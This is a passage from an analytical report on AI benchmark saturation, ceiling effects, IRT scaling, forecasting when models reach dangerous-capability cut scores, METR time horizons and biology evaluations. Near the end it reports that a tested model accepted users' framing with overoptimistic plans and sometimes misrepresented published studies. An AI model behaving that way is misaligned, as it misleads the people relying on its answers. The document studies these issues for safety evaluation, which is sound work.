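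Existing benchmarks have many items that are easy for models. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models that can process images on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, and on 49.7% of the items the models' average accuracy was above 90%. Mandujano Reyes analyzed 29,309 items that 12 language models had answered and found that 88% carried almost no information at the ability of the strongest model. That share fell to 6.5% after allowing for uncertainty in the items' estimated difficulties. Even then, only two of the 66 pairs of models could be separated with confidence.

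Relying on hard items is also a problem because many of them are defective. The *MMGist* tests included 695 items that no model answered correctly, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those were defective. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that items with suspected errors had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, while the others averaged −0.10. The software that estimates difficulty treats an item with a wrong answer key as a very hard question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that even for the five best models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, 42% to 48% of mistakes were on images flagged as mislabeled.

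Land and Bikel's method can often distinguish hard questions from those with a wrong answer key. Stronger models do better than weaker ones on hard questions, but no better, or even worse, on questions with a wrong key. When every model fails a question, however, the pattern of answers is the same whether the question is hard or broken, so an expert has to check it. A developer whose best model is near the ceiling most needs to trust these questions.

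### Whether every logit is the same size

The calculations above treat one logit as the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale, which is a modeling choice. *The Bit Scale* explains that the ability scale in IRT is arbitrary, and analysts can stretch or squeeze it in any way that keeps test-takers in the same order. The predicted answers stay the same, but the information curves change greatly. On a test of equally difficult items, the expected percentage is a squeezed version of θ, so the error can shrink on one scale while it grows on the other.

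Lord's *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974) examined six sets of test data in which harder items appeared to have higher discrimination. Lord showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale would remove this pattern, and the test answers were compatible with either scale. According to *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012), a review for social scientists, psychometricians disagree about whether item response theory (IRT) scales have equal intervals at all.

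The choice of curve changes the numbers moderately. An older form of IRT uses a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, and the two fit most data about equally well. On the logistic scale, moving from 95% to 99% takes 56% as large a gain in ability as moving from 50% to 95%. On the normal scale, it takes 41% as large a gain. Between scores of 50% and 99%, the standard error of ability grows fivefold on the logistic scale and threefold on the normal scale. A forecaster who assumes that ability grows steadily must therefore choose a scale for that growth, and the choice can change the forecast date.

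Near the ceiling, gaining a logit means dividing the number of mistakes by about 2.7. Anyone who measures progress in logits assumes that, on a 100-question test, going from five mistakes to two is about as much progress as going from 50 to 27. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the ability is for and can't be determined from the test results.

Part of the problem remains on any scale. Suppose one model scores 95 on 100 sound items and another scores 100. The second model does better on all five items where their results differ. If the two were equally able, each of those items would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all come up the same way one time in 16. The usual standard for statistical significance is one time in 20, so the perfect score is not significantly better than the 95. Even a far more capable model could not have done better, because only five items were left on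 which to show a difference, compared with 50 if the first model had scored 50.

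## Matching experts and saturating a test are different events

In its 2025 model card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as saturated because the model had beaten the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. That score could be near the ceiling only if more than half the questions were impossible to get right, which was implausible given how carefully they had been reviewed.

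Anthropic had treated passing the score of a particular group of people as the same event as saturating the test.

### Matching, stagnation and saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test can yield. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. They deliberately left human scores out of the definition because good expert baselines are often missing, and because models can still differ from one another after all of them have passed the experts.

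The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which models passed experts while still far from the maximum score. The experts, who had PhDs or equivalent experience, scored 38%. Models first beat that baseline in early 2024 and kept improving. By 2025 they exceeded it by about 60%, which corresponds to a score of roughly 61%, more than 20 points above the experts.

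LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace its questions, is an example of stagnation. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%. The models may all have had the same weaknesses, or about a fifth of the questions may have been faulty. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

Stagnation can also end suddenly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Human testers had shown that every game was solvable, so the models were far below the test's ceiling. OpenAI's Astra later pulled far ahead, which the foundation called a step-function change. When presenting their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cited the original ARC-AGI as another case where stagnation later ended.

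MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is saturated. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, or between nine mistakes and four.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated whenever it no longer separates the models of interest, even if they score well below the ceiling. LiveBench would count as saturated under this definition. When a developer calls a test saturated, readers need to check whether it means that models have passed the experts, that their scores are too close to tell them apart, or that they have reached the ceiling.

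### The saturation index

To measure how tightly the best models bunch together, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the top five on a benchmark. They subtract the fifth-best score from the best and divide the gap by its standard error, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large.

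Suppose the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points. If the best model leads the fifth by 3 points, R is 2 and the index is exp(−4), or about 0.02. If the lead is only 0.5 points, R is one-third and the index is exp(−1/9), or about 0.89. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins:

| Index | Level of saturation | Gap between first and fifth model, if its standard error is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
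| Below 0.01 | Very low | More than 3.2 points |
| 0.01 to 0.3 | Low | 1.6 to 3.2 points |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Moderate | 0.9 to 1.6 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | High | 0.5 to 0.9 points |
| 0.9 and above | Very high | Less than 0.5 points |

The bins are less strict than an ordinary significance test. At the usual 95% level, two scores differ significantly only if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. A benchmark with an index of 0.2 is in the "low" bin, yet the gap between its first and fifth models would not be significant at that level.

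The standard error itself is unusual. The ordinary formula divides by the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, as fractions. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. The ordinary formula would give the largest ones tiny standard errors, so they would almost always look unsaturated.

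This choice treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, or "very high". Counting all 500 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, or "low". LiveBench's index would drop much less, from 0.99 to about 0.70.

The formula also contains no independent estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. This is how LiveBench, at 79%, gets a higher index than MATH-500, at 99%. The index can show that models' scores are close together, but to find out whether those scores can still rise, somebody has to estimate the real ceiling, for example by checking the answer key.

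The result also depends on which models are in the comparison. In the invented test of 100 questions, the best five of the developer's seven models score 70, 85, 91, 94 and 95, which gives an index of 0.09. Suppose rival companies release three more models that score 94 or 95. The top five are then within one point of each other and the index rises to 0.99, although the test is the same and the best score is still 95. Conversely, one model that scores well above the rest lowers the index, even if the other four remain level.

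### What happened on 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from model cards and technical reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, number of items and who wrote the questions.

The paper examines which benchmark properties are associated with saturation. Its text refers to five hypotheses, but its table lists six. Under these hypotheses, benchmarks saturate faster if they have public test data, use only English, contain machine-written items, offer fixed answer options, are old and popular, or build their questions from templates.

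Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29 of 60, had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Because the index doesn't account for the ceiling, some of the 29, including LiveBench, are stagnated rather than saturated. The count also depends on the formula. When the researchers used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin, though their order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

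Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items had the most consistent effects in an analysis of all the properties together. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap gives a lower index.

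Hiding the test data did not visibly protect benchmarks from saturation, but only four of the 60 had private data, too few to rule out even a fairly large benefit. If the finding held generally, it would matter for dangerous-capability tests, many of which developers keep private. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from learning the answers in training.

The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 benchmarks offering fixed options and 31 asking for open-ended answers. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between them. Switching to written answers can create room above the experts' scores, as it did on ProtocolQA, but this result suggests that the switch won't by itself stop models' scores from bunching together later.

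Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated after long use. However, crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of age from that of expert curation. The result is still mildly encouraging for tests of dangerous biology, which specialists usually write.

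### When models passed the experts in biology

In June 2025, Ho and Berg surveyed the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg also plotted models' scores over time on eleven public question sets. In early 2023, models scored below experts on most of them. By mid-2025, models scored clearly above experts, and on most sets they were approaching a perfect score.

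On many of these sets, models passed the experts and approached the ceiling within about two years. The two events are bound to come close together on a test like multiple-choice ProtocolQA, where the expert score was already most of the way to the maximum. This may be why people confuse them.

On VCT, matching experts and saturating the test are far apart. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a 2025 talk by a SecureBio researcher, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist. OpenAI first released that model in May 2024, and SecureBio published VCT in 2025. Models had therefore reached the typical expert's level before the test came out, so no developer could have used it to forecast when they would.

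Beating the best expert took much longer. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on VCT and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. "Matching experts" on this test can therefore refer to events almost two years apart, depending on whether models are compared with the median expert or the best one. The best expert is also an unreliable standard, because SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions.

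The table shows when models passed the experts on several tests and how they scored later. "By April 2026" means that GPT-5.5 passed the experts in that month's tests, though earlier models may also have done so.

| Test | Expert score | When models passed the experts | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% (2025) |
| Most public question sets in Epoch AI's survey | Varies | Between early 2023 and mid-2025 | Approaching 100% |
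| VCT | Average 22.1% | Median expert matched in 2024; every expert passed by April 2026 | 52.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| SecureBio's molecular biology test | Median below 33% | Every expert by April 2026 | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| SecureBio's human pathogens test | Median below 31% | Every expert by April 2026 | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| World-Class Biology | Average below 15% | By April 2026, every expert except one who answered only two questions | 53.2% (GPT-5.5) |

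SecureBio's tests could still measure improvement after models passed the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that a newer model beat all previously tested models on three of the four SecureBio tests in the table. A developer that had retired these tests once models passed the experts would have missed that improvement.

VCT scores may now be stagnating, since four recent models scored between 55% and 61%. The formula gives an index of 0.87 ("high") for those four scores, but 0.09 ("low") if all 322 questions are counted in full. The scores also come from two organizations that may have run the test differently, so it is too early to say that VCT can no longer separate the best models. SecureBio now publishes its results on a live dashboard, partly to detect when its tests saturate.

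These tests have room above the individual expert because several specialists write and check the answer key. Donoughe, who wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* (2026) on stepping down as head of SecureBio's AI group, expects this room to run out. Once models outperform the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer supply correct answers to harder questions, and tests built from their knowledge will be unable to measure further improvement. Matching experts and saturating the test would then be the same event, but the experts would be the specialists who wrote the key, working together.

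## Forecasting the date when a score near the ceiling is reached

A developer that needs six months to prepare its safeguards has to predict when a model will reach the cut score. The higher the cut score, the less accurate that prediction will be, even if the developer knows exactly how fast models are improving.

### From an error in ability to an error in the date

If models gain one logit every six months, a forecaster who misjudges a model's ability by half a logit will get the date wrong by three months. In general, the error in the date is the error in ability divided by the rate of progress.

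Take again the test of 100 sound items of equal difficulty, with ability growing by one logit every six months. Suppose the forecaster knows that rate and the items' difficulty exactly. Luck on individual items still shifts the date on which a model's score reaches the cut score:

| Cut score | Points gained per month at that score | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of the date (months) |
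|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.165 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

At a cut score of 99%, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly a year in each direction. Using 400 items instead of 100 would halve every error in the last column.

Any realistic curve a forecaster fits will flatten as the score approaches its maximum, and where the curve is flat, a small error in the score produces a large error in the forecast date. The choice of curve affects only how quickly the date error grows as the score nears the maximum.

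In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the rate of progress, and errors in that estimate matter more for cut scores further from the observed scores. Suppose two models released six months apart score 50% and 73% on this test, a gain of one logit with a standard error of 0.3. Extending that trend gives a standard error of 1.9 months for the date when ability reaches the 80% level, 4.6 months for the 95% level and 7.6 months for the 99% level. Including luck on individual items raises these standard errors to 2.4, 5.4 and 9.7 months. The date for a high cut score is therefore hard to forecast both because the curve is flat there and because the cut score is far from the scores already observed.

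### When the forecaster has the ceiling wrong

These figures are for a benchmark in which every item is sound. If the answer key has errors, a forecaster who doesn't know about them will expect the score to rise faster than it can.

Let c be the cut score and d the true ceiling, both as fractions. A forecaster who believes the ceiling is 100% calculates that a model needs to be ln(c/(1 − c)) logits above the items' difficulty. It really needs to be ln(c/(d − c)) logits above it. The difference is

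delay = ln((1 − c)/(d − c))

If 4% of items are wrongly keyed, reaching a cut score of 95% takes an extra ln(0.05/0.01) = ln 5, or 1.6 logits, of ability. At one logit every six months, that is a delay of 9.7 months. If 6% are wrongly keyed, the ceiling is 94%, so greater ability cannot raise the score to 95%.

| Wrongly keyed items | Delay at a cut score of 50% | Delay at 80% | Delay at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
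| 2% | 0.2 months | 0.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 4% | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 6% | 0.8 months | 2.1 months | Never reached |

Errors in the answer key lower a model's score without delaying the capability itself. If the danger begins at the ability that would earn 95% on a sound test, a developer whose test has the wrong answer keyed for 6% of its items will have a dangerous model whose score stays below the cut score. Adding more items with the same share of errors won't help. These errors always delay the warning, whereas chance can make it early or late.

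A cut score taken from experts who sat the same test gives some protection against broken items, because the experts lost points on them too. A model that matches their score has roughly matched their skill at answering the questions. The forecast date can still be wrong if the developer misjudges the ceiling. In the invented test, where the ceiling is 96, a developer who assumed it was 100 would forecast a date about four months too early for a model to match the experts' score of 92.

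### How a slowing score can look like slowing progress

Judged by points alone, the seven models in the invented series seem to stall, although each improved on the last by one logit. Converting scores to logits is the obvious remedy, but it requires the right ceiling:

| Change in score | Gain in logits, assuming a ceiling of 100 | Gain in logits, using the true ceiling of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 48 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
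| 48 to 70 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 70 to 85 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 85 to 91 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 91 to 94 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 94 to 95 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

(The gains in the last column aren't all exactly 1 because the scores are rounded to whole numbers.) With the wrong ceiling, the last gain looks only a fifth as large as the first. A developer could then conclude that it has years to prepare, even though its next model will be as big an improvement as any before it.

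It is hard to estimate the ceiling from early scores, because a curve that will level off at 94% looks almost the same as one that will level off at 100% until they begin to flatten. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar point when explaining why METR doesn't fit this kind of curve to its own trend over time. When only the rising part is visible, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the maximum. It is safer to check the items or give the same models a harder test. If scores on the harder test keep rising at the old rate, the slowdown probably came from the first test.

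### A forecast from February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict scores about a year ahead on three tests of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. The tests were SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) and RE-Bench (engineering tasks from machine-learning research). A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the expert baseline.

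One forecast of scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench began by fitting a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. The forecast then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into test scores. The assumed ceiling was 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For RE-Bench it was 1.67, based on estimates of the best achievable result on each task.

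Elicitation is the work that goes into the prompts, tools and software around a model. The low-elicitation forecast used one simple setup for every model, while the high-elicitation forecast also drew on the best published results.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Later milestone | Forecast date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (low), 87% (high) | 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
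| Cybench | 55% (low), 66% (high) | 90%, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1, the expert baseline | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Halfway through the period, progress on SWE-bench Verified was close to the forecast. The best public setup for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62% when the forecast was made. A straight line in logits from that score to the forecast 87% in January 2026 gives about 78% for August 2025. The best score that month was about 75%, according to Aaron Staley's comment in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). By this rough comparison, progress was a little over a month behind the forecast.

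For RE-Bench, the forecast now looks too cautious. METR reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed four RE-Bench tasks on 86% to 100% of its attempts. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had passed the same four on 0% to 50%. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scale from pass rates, but these results are hard to reconcile with a score of 0.73 unless METR's pass marks are far below expert level. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they were fitted mostly to models that improved through pretraining. Reasoning models, which use more computing power while answering, were only just appearing at the time.

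The forecast dates are much less certain than the forecast scores might suggest. The interval for 90% on SWE-bench Verified covers almost two years, and the one for Cybench covers three. All the intervals extend further after the forecast date than before it, as expected when dividing by an uncertain rate of progress. A true rate of half the estimate would double the wait, adding more time than a rate of twice the estimate would remove.

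A milestone in the middle of the range is easier to forecast, but that can't make up for a lack of data. The RE-Bench interval is the widest, at nearly eight years, even though a score of 1 is only 60% of the assumed maximum, well within the steep part of the curve. METR had supplied scores for just eight models, and the forecast implied slow progress. Going from 0.73 to 1 in eleven months is a gain of about one logit every 17 months, and slower progress turns each error in ability into a larger error in the date.

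Elicitation mattered even more on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. Using the simple setup moved the forecast date for reaching 90% from March 2026 to January 2028. A developer whose own testers get less out of a model than outsiders do could therefore forecast a date that is nearly two years too late.

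The ceiling could also have made the forecast inaccurate. The low-elicitation forecast implies progress of about one logit a year. At that rate, if 4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass, models would reach 90% about six months later than forecast. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, models would never reach 90%.

### METR's time horizon

METR tried to avoid the limits of a percentage score by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

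To find it, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits the curve

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon has no maximum and could in principle be a month or a year, but the task suite has a longest task. Once a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

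The suite had nearly reached that point by the end of 2025. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

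These intervals are easier to interpret as spans of time. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the old interval for Opus 4.5 covered about 15 months of progress and the new one about nine.

The improvement lasted only a few weeks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the suite, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, while other accounts give an upper end of 60 hours. The wider interval covers almost 16 months of progress, so the model could have been anywhere from slightly better than Opus 4.5 to more than a year ahead of it. In its progress report for February, METR described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

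Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative. The suite could not have reliably shown when a model reached 24 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had just tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The upper end of the interval was lower than Opus 4.6's even though the central estimate was higher, which shows how little an upper bound means this close to the end of a suite.

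### How METR's choices affect the estimate

Near the end of the suite, the estimate also depends heavily on how METR analyzes the results. Its curve assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but this was wrong for Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Fitting those failures made the curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. When METR counted all those short tasks as successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were strictly better.

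Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model had scored so well on the four RE-Bench tasks. At 131 days per doubling, a handful of tasks made a difference of more than three months. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, since tasks with overestimated times are more likely to be ranked among the longest than tasks with underestimated times. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

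The rate of progress is better established than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which would shift every forecast date by about five months without changing the trend's slope.

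Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the growth rate. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. A tenfold increase in the horizon would take about 18 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

Doublings may also not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a straight line through both ranges treats easy and hard doublings as equivalent.

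*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major update on November 20. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Recent models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these extend the measurement to new kinds of work, but they are hard to turn into a trend that can be used to forecast a date. Matt Putz of METR expects that difficulty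 to continue.

### Whether a broader scale solves the problem

When models have nearly mastered a test, harder tests and ratings such as Elo can still distinguish the best ones. A forecaster could use these to estimate ability, then calculate when it will be high enough to reach the cut score on the original test.

Pimpale and colleagues found some evidence that forecasts improve when they first predict a general measure of capability and then use it to predict the benchmark score. They tested their methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting Elo ratings first reduced the error to 9.5 points, and first predicting a combined measure of the models' other benchmark scores reduced it to 8.2. However, some of these tests involved forecasts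 only two months ahead, so they don't show how well the approach works over a year or more. The combined measure also saturates when all the benchmarks in it do. Elo ratings don't, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool.

A broader scale makes the ability estimate more precise, but the forecaster still has to convert that estimate into a score on a particular test, and the conversion will be wrong if the forecaster assumes the wrong ceiling. If the true ceiling is 94% but the forecaster assumes it is above 95%, the forecast will show a date for reaching 95% with little uncertainty, even though no model will reach that score.

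The conversion also assumes that general ability and the skill in question rise together. Elo and the combined benchmark measure, both meant to capture general ability, shared only 74% of their variance. General ability may be even less closely tied to a narrow skill such as troubleshooting virus experiments, where one specialized dataset or tool could make a model much better than its general ability would suggest.

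Converting benchmark scores into time horizons can introduce large errors. Some forecasters have estimated time horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, these estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times the one Google measured. Each gap is more than five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at 131 days per doubling. Part of the gap arises because METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while work inside a company is messier. Safety thresholds usually concern messy work too, so forecasters have to account for the same gap.

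Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Psychometricians already dispute whether the logit does. If Lewis is right, benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, which undermines many claims about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Forecasts of a date are less affected, because they need only an index that has risen predictably over time and a known point on it where the danger begins. Stretching part of the index would change the shape of the trend but not when models pass that point. The choice of scale still matters when the forecaster extends the trend beyond the data.

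A predictable trend can also change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the Epoch index since October 2025 as before. A developer that had expected to reach a threshold in 12 months at the old rate would reach it in about six at the new one.

Once a test's scores have begun to flatten, a broader scale is the better basis for a forecast, provided the developer forecasts the ability and not just the score. If the developer predicted that its models would reach the relevant ability in March, and by then the score has stopped at 94%, it has a reason to check the answer key for errors before deciding that it has more time.

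## What crossing one threshold reveals about the next

Suppose the forecast date arrives and a model scores 92 on the invented test, the same as the specialists. The developer switches on the safeguards it has prepared and considers the next threshold, which describes a more dangerous ability. Its model might be years away from that ability or might already have it, and the score of 92 may be little help in telling which.

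### A lower bound, and a fading upper bound

The reasoning goes like this:

1. A model reaches the experts' score.
2. The test has few questions harder than the experts can manage.
3. A model slightly better than the experts and one far better than them therefore get almost the same score.
4. Reaching the experts' score shows that a model is at least about as able as they are, but puts no limit on how much more able it might be.

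Even the lower bound is approximate, because a model can reach the experts' score without having their skill. Its training data may have included the answers, or it may have been lucky. On the invented test, a model half a logit less able than the specialists would still score 92 or more over a fifth of the time. Lucky results become more common when a developer tests several versions of a model and reports the best score, as Anthropic has done in biology, though that practice errs on the side of caution.

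Only some tests are short of hard questions. Multiple-choice ProtocolQA leaves little room to score above the experts. On VCT, the best models still get about 40% of the questions wrong, so unless most of those questions are flawed, there is virology that the models can't do.

Whether slightly better and far better models score alike also depends on how far above the cut score they are. The invented test has 96 sound questions, and the table shows the ability each score implies.

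| Model's score | Mistakes on sound questions | Ability relative to the specialists (95% interval, logits) | Furthest it could be ahead of them, at one logit every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 4 | 1.0 below to 1.3 above | 8 months |
| 94 | 2 | 0.6 below to 2.8 above | 17 months |
| 95 | 1 | 0.3 below to 5.1 above | 2.5 years |
| 96 | 0 | At least 0.1 above | No limit |

Strictly speaking, only a perfect score leaves ability with no upper bound. A model that exactly matches the specialists makes enough mistakes to show that it isn't far ahead of them. But three more correct answers raise the upper limit on its lead from eight months to two and a half years, and the first model to pass a cut score rarely matches it exactly. In the series of seven models, the fifth scores 91 and the sixth scores 94.

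These limits also apply only to questions like those on the test. If the next threshold concerns a different kind of ability, the developer needs a different test.

### Why CB-2 needs its own tests

CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, concerns weapons that already exist. People already know how to make them, so specialists can write test questions with a reliable answer key. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and nobody has an answer key for those. A model might answer every CB-1 question correctly whether or not it could invent a new weapon.

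Anthropic has also had trouble defining CB-2. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" teams with moderate resources and expert backing to develop weapons that could kill far more people than past catastrophes did. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already met this definition because they make people more productive. It applied a stricter standard, roughly what a team would gain from constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. The current definition, which is about replacing scarce specialists, is closer to that standard.

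Experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defense tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos 5.1. They rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it a 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4. For Mythos Preview, it had said that it would consider 4s from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three, a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability.

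These ratings can give an upper bound because the scale has room above the model. Anthropic also identified four specific weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely had new ideas and tended to propose the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing and gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found.
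- It gave guesses as firm estimates and made plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

Better prompts and supporting software reduced some of these problems, but the lack of new ideas persisted.

Another exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The two teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. If a generalist with a model can do nearly as well as a specialist, the model is already replacing some scarce expertise. With only five teams, though, the result could reflect the particular people involved, and an ordinary specialist is not one of the few world-leading experts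 that CB-2 describes.

The upper bound may also be too low. Most of the experts used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were worse in that version than in the final model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence. It also gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5, although it found that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2.

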